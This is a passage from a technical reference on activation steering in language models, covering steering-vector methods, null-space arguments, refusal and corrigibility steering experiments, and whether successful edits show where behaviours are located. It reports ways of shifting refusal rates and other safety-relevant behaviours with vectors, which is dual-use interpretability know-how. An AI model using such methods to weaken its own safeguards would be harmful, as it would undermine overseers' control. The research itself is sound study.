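FishBack penalizes a direction if the output responds to it, while COAST penalizes a direction if activations are usually large along it, so the two methods can give the same direction very different penalties. A topic direction with no influence on the output would have no penalty under FishBack but could have a large one under COAST. The reverse would hold for a rarely used direction to which the output is very sensitive. If COAST didn't fix the length of the activation, its solution would move along M⁻¹d, which has the same form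 as the Fisher discriminant and likewise doesn't take the output into account.

When M treats all directions equally, COAST simply rotates h toward d. Comparing COAST with plain rotation therefore shows what M contributes. Nguyen and colleagues steered how readily four models refused requests, and measured accuracy on six sets of unrelated questions. These are averages (%) over a range of steering strengths:

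| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The covariance made very little difference. COAST did much better than Activation Addition, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same rate of steering success. But plain rotation nearly matched COAST, so most of this advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length.

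Nguyen and colleagues also report that their cost predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six question sets in Qwen2.5 14B. The points in this analysis came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering moves the activation further and lowers accuracy, so the plain distance from h to x might predict the loss just as well. A better test would compare edits of equal length that have different costs under M.

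COAST slowed text generation by only 0.9% to 4%, while FishBack needs a few hundred partial passes through an 8-billion-parameter model for each sentence.

### The limits of a local approximation

Picozzi's predicted and measured changes match closely for small pushes, but useful steering often takes large ones. Avoiding sensitive directions can make the predictions less accurate, because it can require a longer step, which is more likely to leave the region where the derivatives are accurate. In the worked example, FishBack's step has length 0.82, while the step along q, the shortest that produces the concept change, has length 0.71.

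FishBack bounds the step length within which its cost estimate can be trusted, then tests longer steps in a small synthetic model. These steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the bound, but the computed direction was still almost identical to the true best one, with median cosine similarities of at least 0.997. A direction can evidently remain useful after its cost estimate has failed, though the synthetic model is much simpler than a transformer and the concept change in the test was small.

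In real models, FishBack divides a large change into 30 steps and updates the direction after each one. For the 8-billion-parameter models, it uses the Jacobian from the starting point at every step. Recomputing the Jacobian at each step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, which FishBack attributes to errors in the repeated estimates.

Text generation adds a further difficulty because steering one token changes the context for every later token. Entesari and colleagues study this for vectors added just before the output, where no Jacobian is needed. They adjust the vectors for each prompt to raise a reward, and replace the usual penalty on the vectors' length with one based on how much they change the token probabilities. For small vectors, the gradient of this penalty closely matches the gradient of the change in the whole reply. The error grows with the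 square of the vectors' size, and they note that their result does not guarantee accuracy for large interventions. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, covering human preferences and programming.

Even an exact calculation would depend on using KL divergence to measure side effects. Replacing "big" with "large" can increase the divergence as much as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. A low divergence is some reassurance against damage because the predictions hardly changed, but a high one can come from either harmless or harmful changes.

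### Searching for behaviours without labels

Sensitivity can also help to find steering vectors when the experimenter has no behaviour in mind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced a method for this, known as MELBO. It adds a vector v at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, for one prompt, it solves

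maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

where zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t when v is present. The limit R is essential, because otherwise the vector could increase its effect just by growing. The method needs no contrast pairs, target replies or labels. People read the steered text afterwards and decide what each vector does.

Training from different starting points gives different vectors. The experimenter can also require each new vector to be orthogonal to the previous ones. This approach later produced many orthogonal vectors for writing code. Like the steering strength, R needs tuning, but an intermediate value gave fluent and varied text in most of MELBO's examples.

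Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the model's ordinary reply. The post concludes that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be important to the model's later calculations. That is reasonable if "important" means that later layers respond strongly to it. But the model may not rely on the direction in ordinary text, and the effect may not be interesting. In one test, most of the 32 trained vectors also only rephrased the reply.

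One of the more useful vectors, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the base model Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The training objective contained no information about correct answers. A follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, fits a shallow network to the effect that a push to the activations has across ten or more layers, and uses that network's input directions as steering vectors.

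Power steering replaces MELBO's training with the Jacobian. For a small v, the change in the later activation is about Jv, so the problem becomes

maximise ‖Jv‖, subject to ‖v‖ = 1

The solution is the top right singular vector of J, the direction that J stretches most. Power iteration finds it without computing the whole matrix. It starts with a random v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, scaled back to length one. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by 1. Each round multiplies the first component by 9 relative to the second, so components that start equal are in a ratio of 729 to 1 after three rounds. Running this on several vectors at once, while keeping them orthogonal, also gives the next most stretched directions.

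In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand report that power steering takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, few enough to search every pair in a model. They compared it with MELBO and Contrastive Activation Addition in Qwen3-14B, on seven sets of questions about behaviours such as corrigibility. Power steering and MELBO, which don't use labels, both steered more strongly than Contrastive Activation Addition. Power steering nearly matched MELBO on the model's scores for the possible answers, but MELBO was modestly better when another model judged the written replies. The linear approximation used in power steering therefore captured most of what MELBO's training found, with less compute.

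In a smaller test of corrigibility in the same model, steering at high strength with either unlabelled method often prevented the model from giving a clear answer, but steering with the difference in means never did. The unlabelled methods also had an advantage because each produced 12 vectors, from which the experimenter picked one after looking at its effect on the answers, while the difference in means produced only one.

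### Large effects that do not help

In another arithmetic example, a search over 378 pairs of layers in the base model Qwen3-1.7B used a single prompt that defined two variables and asked for their product. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the best vector on this kind of problem and several others.

| Task | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 7.5 | 80.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0 | 71.2 |
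| Three variables | 6.2 | 85.0 |
| Chained operations | 11.2 | 83.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Hard word problems | 79.0 | 68.0 |

The model could already multiply, with 97.5% accuracy when asked directly. The vector seems to have made it work out the variables instead of copying the pattern of earlier examples. The same vector made the model worse at hard word problems, which it usually solved without steering. The steering strength was tuned for the first task, so a lower strength might have done less harm.

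This vector had the second-largest effect for its pair of layers, and the experimenter classed the one with the largest effect as bad, so effect size alone would not have identified it. Elsewhere in the search, some vectors greatly changed the next-token probabilities but only altered the formatting or added one odd token before an otherwise normal reply. Power steering measures the length of the change in a later activation, which doesn't show whether the change affects arithmetic, punctuation or nothing a reader would notice.

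In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the most sensitive directions work against the intended behaviour. They take the loss −log p(y), where y is a token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and compute the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. The main term of this matrix is FishBack's G, averaged over prompts and multiplied by the square of the steering strength, so its top directions should be roughly the ones that FishBack penalises most.

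The team tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three models. In each of these 36 conditions, they steered with only the part of a difference-in-means vector that lay along the 15 most sensitive directions. Their score was the probability of the desired token minus that of an opposing one. On average, this score was negative for more than half of the inputs in every condition. For positive sentiment, the share ranged from 60% to 88%.

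These figures probably make the sensitive directions look worse than they are. The score compares two tokens under steering, not the same token before and after, so it could be negative even if the vector had no effect. Azizi and colleagues also found that, on three of the four behaviours, the full difference in means pointed the wrong way at most layers, and a part of it could easily do the same. However, they report that the sensitive directions disrupted control with either sign, which suggests noise more than a consistent push in the wrong direction.

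The results from removing these directions are more persuasive. The sensitive part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed almost the same way as the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.974. Yet it did better than the original in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote free text. This fits FishBack's theory, although removal is a cruder correction. In the worked example, it corresponds to the step (0, 1), which is better than ignoring G but worse than the best step. However, removal produces a fixed vector that can be reused on any prompt, and finding the sensitive directions took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

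## Different vectors with the same effect

Two very different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the output depends only on informality, so adding the difference in means (1, 2) changes it by the same amount as adding the output gradient (1, 0).

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which may leave room for many such duplicates. If hundreds of vectors have the same effect, most are probably longer or have more side effects than necessary. The number of duplicates is therefore a clue to how far a typical vector is from the best one.

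### The null-space argument

Let J be the Jacobian of the model's token scores with respect to the activation. A small push αv changes the scores by about αJv. Now suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves the output unchanged to first order. Any working vector v therefore belongs to an infinite family v + βv₀ whose members point in different directions but have the same first-order effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this calculation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

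Testing more prompts helps only if it shrinks the null space. Each prompt has its own Jacobian, and v₀ stays undetectable only if every Jacobian maps it to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that different prompts probe the same few output directions, so their null spaces largely coincide and extra data can't distinguish the vectors.

Even if they are right, there can still be a single best vector if we also require it to be the shortest of those that produce the same output. The shortest member of the family is unique, and we can find it by removing the part of v that lies in the null space. In the two-coordinate example, this turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). FishBack's pseudoinverse similarly leaves out directions with no measurable effect.

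### Whether the null space exists

The argument requires J to have a null space, and the shape of J doesn't guarantee one. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of the activation, so in Llama 3.1 8B it has more than 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A map into a larger space doesn't have to lose anything. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) makes this point about the last step, from the final activation to the token probabilities. Every direction may affect the prediction at that step, but some have a much larger effect than others.

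Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the Jacobian of every layer in three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer stretched its most sensitive direction about a hundred to a million times as much as its least sensitive one, depending on the layer. These ratios are finite, so no layer completely erases a direction, and neither do all the layers together. The normalisation before the output does erase one direction, because it discards the final activation's length, but that direction changes with the prompt.

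No direction vanishes completely, but most shrink as they pass through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the result, a measure similar to FishBack's count of influential directions. The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for a push at the last layer, but only 6.7 for a push at the first. They ran each layer on one token at a time, so these figures leave out any influence that travels through other tokens.

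The null-space argument therefore still holds approximately. Suppose that v₀ moves the output a thousandth as much as v does for the same length. As long as the linear approximation held, we could add ten times v's length along v₀ and change the output by only 1% of v's effect. But adding that much may well leave the region where the approximation holds, and v₀ might then change the output substantially.

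A fixed steering vector also has to work on many prompts. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt has a null space, but no nonzero direction lies in both. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over ordinary text. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B they got 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions, or 86%, which would leave little room for different vectors to have the same effect on every prompt. This is weak evidence, because they inferred the rank from counts of SAE directions, and their 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, more than twice the number of dimensions. It is still a reason to doubt that directions with no effect on one prompt have no effect on any prompt.

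### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They extracted difference-in-means vectors from 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and added them at the middle layer. Classifiers then scored how strongly each reply showed the trait.

In the main test, they drew random unit vectors v⊥ orthogonal to v and compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

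These gaps are about the size that chance alone would produce. If the replies in the two conditions varied independently, even two identical vectors would give an average absolute d of about 0.11 with 100 prompts each. The random vectors therefore had almost no detectable effect, but this may only be because they were short compared with v, which kept its natural length. The paper doesn't report that length. If it was 10, adding v⊥ would turn v by less than six degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original).

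Small pushes may also fail for a reason unrelated to a null space. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) discusses activation plateaus, in which later layers hardly respond to a change in an ordinary activation until the change passes a threshold that depends on its direction. A random vector of length one could fall below this threshold even if a longer vector in the same direction would change the output a great deal.

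The paper's other results on trait scores are less uniform than the main one. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested 50 random directions one at a time, the average d was above their threshold for sentiment in both models (0.291 and 0.265) and for politeness in Llama (0.243). When they compared kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used for extraction. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but d already divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise would normally make it smaller.

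An appendix contains a fairer test, in which v⊥ has the same length as v. It measures the distance between the model's next-token scores before and after each change:

| Trait | Qwen, adding v | Qwen, then adding v⊥ | Llama, adding v | Llama, then adding v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
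| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

A vector in the null space would produce zeros in the v⊥ columns. The random vector instead moved Qwen's token scores 85–105% as far as the steering vector did, and Llama's 54–84% as far. These distances may overstate the change because they also count a uniform rise in every token's score. Even so, the table provides no evidence that most directions have no effect at the lengths people use for steering.

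Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because they use a different comparison. They divide the effect of adding v⊥ by the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length, and get ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. They take this to show that orthogonal changes are less disruptive than random ones. However, replacing v is a bigger change than adding to it, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost orthogonal to v, which puts the two √2 times their length apart. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, as we would expect if v affects its output more than a random vector does, because replacing v also removes that effect.

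Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied appreciably, finding 57–63 in Llama and 116–139 in Qwen. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 200 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would seem to be in the null space whatever the model. How much activations vary along a direction is also different from how much that direction influences the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimate matches the null space of J.

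### Two vectors that both do little

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. The two vectors' cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their behavioural effects never differed by more than d = 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.54), but their effects differed by only d = 0.19.

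Two vectors that have no effect on the trait would also pass this test perfectly, and the principal component, for example, may have little to do with sentiment. To interpret a gap of 0.19, we need to know how much v changes the trait compared with no steering. If v shifts sentiment by two standard deviations, the two vectors are nearly equivalent, but if it shifts sentiment by only 0.2, the gap is about as large as the effect.

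The paper gives no effect size for this comparison. It plots trait scores as steering strength rises from zero and states that the vectors reliably shift behaviour. The distances in the table above show that v changes the next-token scores, but not that it makes the text more positive. A more convincing experiment would match the vectors in length and report the effects of v against no steering, v⊥ against no steering, and v against v + v⊥.

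Vectors that each work on their own are better evidence for non-uniqueness. Braun's contrast prompts produced vectors that were similarly successful despite cosine similarities as low as 0.07. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for gradient-trained vectors. In one task, the goal was to make the model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London by adding a vector at the end of the codename. Subtracting the codename's average activation from London's gave a simpler vector that also worked well on test questions at early layers. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with these simpler ones, and training again from a different random seed gave a vector that pointed in a different direction.

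Part of the explanation may be that gradient descent doesn't change a component that has no effect on the loss, so whatever the random starting point contributed along that component stays in the final vector. This predicts that penalizing the vectors' length during training would bring vectors from different seeds closer together, which would be easy to check.

Comparisons between vectors from different layers are harder to interpret. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) extracted vectors from several sets of questions to change how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the basis for its answer. In one model, most of the vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. The exception, extracted from the BBH benchmark, aligned with none of the others but still worked on MMLU, a different benchmark. However, it came from layer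 3, much earlier in the model than the others, and two vectors from different layers can have a low cosine similarity but still produce much the same change in the model's activations by the final layer.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

In the most extreme case, from 2024, an experimenter used MELBO, which searches for vectors with large effects without using labels, on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 entries. Adding one of the resulting vectors at layer 8 made the model reply in computer code. The experimenter then looked for other vectors, orthogonal to the first, that had the same effect.

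The method records the activations at layer 16 on one prompt with the original vector applied and averages them over the tokens. It then trains a new vector at layer 8 to reproduce that average. After each step of gradient descent, it removes any component of the new vector along the original or any vector found so far. When training ends, it adds the new vector to those already found and repeats the search.

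At most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in this model. The search produced 1,558 before later ones shrank toward zero, and roughly the first 800 made the model write code. About the first 700 gave almost the same next-token prediction at the end of the training prompt as the original vector. The vectors also worked on other prompts, so the search had not simply overfit to the training prompt.

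MELBO had fixed the original vector's length at 7, while the new vectors had lengths of around 20. When the experimenter scaled some of them down to 7, the model went back to its ordinary reply. The new vectors are therefore duplicates only in a limited sense, since each needs almost three times the original's length to have the same effect.

One proposed explanation is redundancy. A model has to combine writing code with many other features, and it might keep several directions for code so that it can use whichever interferes least with the rest. This could explain a few directions, but the experimenter doubted that a model would need 800.

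Another possibility is that the vectors are artificial inputs that ordinary text never produces. Their large length supports this, although the search did not penalise length and might have found shorter ones if it had. The vectors also work on new prompts, which is some evidence against it. A direct test would be to let the model write code without steering and check whether any of these directions are unusually active.

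A third explanation is that the layers in between turn the effects of different vectors into the same change in activations. A follow-up check on a new prompt found that layer-16 activations were very similar under different coding vectors and much less similar under random ones. The vectors were trained to produce this match on the original prompt, so the check mainly shows that it carries over to others. It doesn't explain why so many different vectors can produce similar activations. Even a linear map can send orthogonal inputs to the same output. If the output is the sum of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise it by 1. But (0.5, 0.5) also raises it by 1, with 71% of the length. When orthogonal vectors have the same effect under a linear map, there is always a shorter vector with that effect.

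### How short a shared direction would have to be

Suppose that all the coding vectors work through one hidden direction, so that the model writes code when the added vector has a large enough component along some unit vector d, and nothing else about the added vector matters. The following calculation, which is original to this reference, shows how efficient d would have to be.

Let c be the component along d that the model needs before it writes code, and let θ₁ to θ₈₀₀ be the coding vectors, with lengths of at most 20. Because they are orthogonal, the squared cosines between d and all of them can't add up to more than 1:

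Σᵢ (d · θᵢ / ‖θᵢ‖)² ≤ 1

Every coding vector works, so each d · θᵢ is at least c, and each term in the sum is at least (c/20)². It follows that

800 (c/20)² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 20/√800 ≈ 0.71

A vector of length 0.71 along d should then be enough to make the model write code. That is a tenth the length of MELBO's original vector and less than 4% the length of the others.

The single-direction explanation therefore tests whether MELBO's vector is optimal. If a vector one tenth as long produces code just as reliably, the original was far from the most efficient way to get this behaviour. Conversely, if the original vector lay exactly along d and needed its full length of 7 to produce code, at most (20/7)² ≈ 8 orthogonal vectors of length 20 could work, but the search found about a hundred times as many.

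The comparison with MELBO has two limitations. The experimenter chose the length of 7, so a shorter version of the original vector might also have worked. MELBO also maximised the overall change at layer 16, and writing code was only the visible result of that change. A proper test would train a vector to produce code while penalising its length, to find the shortest one that works. If a vector of length around 0.7 worked, the single-direction explanation would be much more credible. If the shortest vector found was still close to 7, the explanation would look doubtful, though gradient descent might have missed a shorter one.

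Averages of the coding vectors provide some evidence against the idea that a vector produces code whenever its component along some direction d is at least c. If every coding vector meets that condition, so does the plain average of any number of them, and the average should also produce code. The average of the first 20 did not. Averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so this average had a length of about 4.5. When the experimenter multiplied such averages by √n to restore the length, they produced code again. A vector's total length evidently matters as well as its component along any one direction.

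Two other explanations fit this result better. One is very strong redundancy. If each direction needs a push of 7, it can account for at most eight of the orthogonal vectors, so explaining all 800 would take at least 100 directions. The other is a nonlinear response, with the model switching to code when a push is long enough and lies mostly within some large set of directions. In that case, no short vector along a hidden d exists, and MELBO's original vector may have been quite efficient. Finding the shortest coding vector would help to choose between these explanations and the single direction.

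### Several directions for refusal

Vectors that differ without being orthogonal can share a direction much more easily than orthogonal ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 difference-in-means vectors from different kinds of request that a model might decline, such as requests that are unsafe, are incomplete, or need abilities the model lacks. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were close to orthogonal.

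They then steered the model with each of the 11 vectors on 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse and half of which are harmless. The table shows the range across vectors for the refusal rate on prompts it should refuse and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Steering strength | Refusal (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97 | 20–29 |
| 30 | 91–99 | 38–82 |
| 60 | 94–100 | 47–100 |
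| 100 | 98–100 | 88–100 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the vectors give nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At a strength of 100 this is almost inevitable, because the model refuses nearly everything whichever vector is used. The results at a strength of 10 are more informative, and the vectors behave alike there too.

Over-refusal varied widely at a strength of 30, but much of this variation may reflect how strongly each vector acts. The vector from requests for help with crimes gave 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at this strength, while the vector from requests that treat the model as a person gave 100% and 66% at a strength of 60. Two vectors can therefore produce a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at different strengths. The absolute rates call for some caution, because the team chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse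 half of the harmless ones, and steering toward refusal should not have lowered that to between 20% and 29%.

Unlike the coding vectors, these vectors have a lot in common. If 11 vectors of equal length had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with their average. Most of the 11 also subtract the same set of harmless examples, which tends to make them more alike. They could therefore all work through a single shared direction, with the rest of each vector making little difference to the refusal rate. In that case, steering along the average direction should give the same trade-off at about three quarters of the strength.

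## What a successful demonstration of steering proves

When one steering vector works, it shows that this kind of edit can produce the behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) called their result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. Such a result holds for the form of intervention, models and prompts tested, even if someone later finds a better vector. But it doesn't show that the vector is the best or only one, that the behaviour is located where the experimenter made the edit, or that the unsteered model uses the same direction.

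### Lower bounds from single vectors

Let S(v) be the score of a vector v, for example the share of fluent replies that show the behaviour. Testing v tells us that

max S(u) ≥ S(v)

where u ranges over all the vectors we could have added at that layer. Every test therefore gives a lower bound on the best possible score. If v works, the bound is high and the existence claim is settled. If v fails, the bound is low and the best score could still be anywhere above it.

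Failing to find a good vector is evidence that none exists if the search would probably have found one. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a good vector exists. If our recipe finds good vectors 90% of the time when they exist, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds them 30% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 41%. A failed difference in means is closer to the second case, because trained vectors often succeed where averages do badly.

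Showing that a steering vector v is optimal requires an upper bound on the score any vector could reach, and testing more vectors can't provide one. A more flexible edit, such as fine-tuning the whole model, can sometimes provide an estimate. If fine-tuning scores barely higher than v, this suggests that no other vector would score much higher on that measure. It remains an estimate because fine-tuning is also a search and may miss the best achievable score.

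It is even harder to show that a steering vector is the only one that produces its effect, and in at least one case it is not, since jacob g w found many orthogonal vectors with very similar effects.

### Truthfulness at chosen and random heads

Researchers often edit a model in one place, see the behaviour change and conclude that the place encodes the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by repeating Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads with 128 outputs each, and made 6,560 pairs of true and false answers from 60% of the TruthfulQA questions.

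They first used the original method, adding a difference in means at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then did the same at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering worked much better at the selected heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and often had no noticeable effect at the random ones. So far, the result seems to support the idea that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

However, the recipe computes its vectors from the same activations as the probes. At a head where true and false answers look alike, the difference in means is mostly noise, so steering there could fail even if another vector would work. To separate the place from the vector, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads. Their loss uses the same quantity Δ as BiPO, the change in the log-probability gap between the true and the false answer, but aims for a fixed target:

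L = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to targets from 5 down to 1. The edit adds this to the residual stream after a layer:

(a · o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and a and bₕ are learned during training. To confine the edit to certain heads, they fix bₕ at zero for all the others. The edit thus adds a fixed direction in each layer, with a strength that depends on the current activations.

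Training edits at every head gave the model a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original recipe did. Training edits at only the 16 probed heads worked about as well, but so did many of the random sets of heads, which had seemed useless under the original recipe. Without the random sets for comparison, the result at the probed heads would have looked like excellent evidence that those heads were the right place to edit. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched training on every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

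If a success rate of five in 24 heads is typical, steering would work at about 210 of the model's heads, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 70 to 430. Success at a head is evidence for that location only if success would be less likely elsewhere. Even if steering were certain to work at the head that encodes truthfulness, success at a given head would raise the odds that it is that head rather than an ordinary one by a factor of at most 24/5, or 4.8. For sets of 16 heads, the factor is close to 1.

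Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone provide "little to no evidence" of where a behaviour is located in a model, whatever the behaviour. Their experiment shows that a successful edit isn't enough to establish location, but it covers only one behaviour in one model. Other behaviours may be much harder to produce by editing a random head. Training edits at random locations as a control would test this.

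The result is less surprising because all the heads write to the same residual stream. Later layers read the sum, which doesn't identify the head that contributed a given vector. Even single-head edits are quite flexible, since Wₕbₕ can be any vector in a space of up to 128 dimensions. And because the method restricts only b, the strength of an edit written through one head can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of heads to write through matters little, but it doesn't show where the unsteered model computes what is true. The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of given answers. They may be connected to what the model represents as true without having special control over the text it generates, though Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence either.

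### The subspace illusion

An edit can also work through a direction that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this happens in activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt while copying in activations from another. To copy only the part along a unit vector v from prompt A to prompt B, we use

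h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Suppose we steer a model along a vector v on prompt B, with a strength that depends on both B and another prompt, A. If the model then treats B as if it had some property of A, v appears to represent that property.

The patch can work only if the two prompts differ along v and moving along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from unrelated directions. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but it has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but hardly varies between ordinary prompts. Patching along the sum of the two uses the prompts' difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

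Their toy network turns an input x into the activation h = (x, 0, x), and then into the output

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The signal passes through the third entry, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, but the third entry, which normally carries the signal, still equals 1.

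This can happen even more easily with ordinary steering, because the experimenter chooses the strength, so the prompts don't need to differ along v. Adding 2 to the dormant entry raises the output by 4, even though that entry is zero for every input. Successful steering along a direction therefore can't show that the model normally uses it.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction that carries the signal. They searched both the residual stream after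 layer 8 and the 3,072 internal activities of that layer's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The block compresses these activities into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the block's output.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of 100% would leave the model with no preference on average.

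| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the residual stream, every direction connects to some later component, so the test in the last row removes the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read. Removing that part made little difference, whereas the direction in the feed-forward block lost most of its effect. Patching the whole block had no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect, which suggests that such directions exist whatever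 the block has learned.

They acknowledge that the block could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, a similar direction should exist in almost every feed-forward block between two parts of a model that communicate. It would be surprising if all these blocks contained hidden signals that cancel exactly.

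Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also show that removing a direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on the output, can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the third entry's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that remainder from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

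By the same calculation, the illusory direction gives 2.6, so the test makes the good direction look worse than the illusory one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that the original code scales the remainders back to length one, and both directions then give the full output of 5. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in the toy network, where the output is a single number. This criticism of the test is fair, but the example still holds because patching along (1, 1, 0) works without changing the entry that carries the signal.

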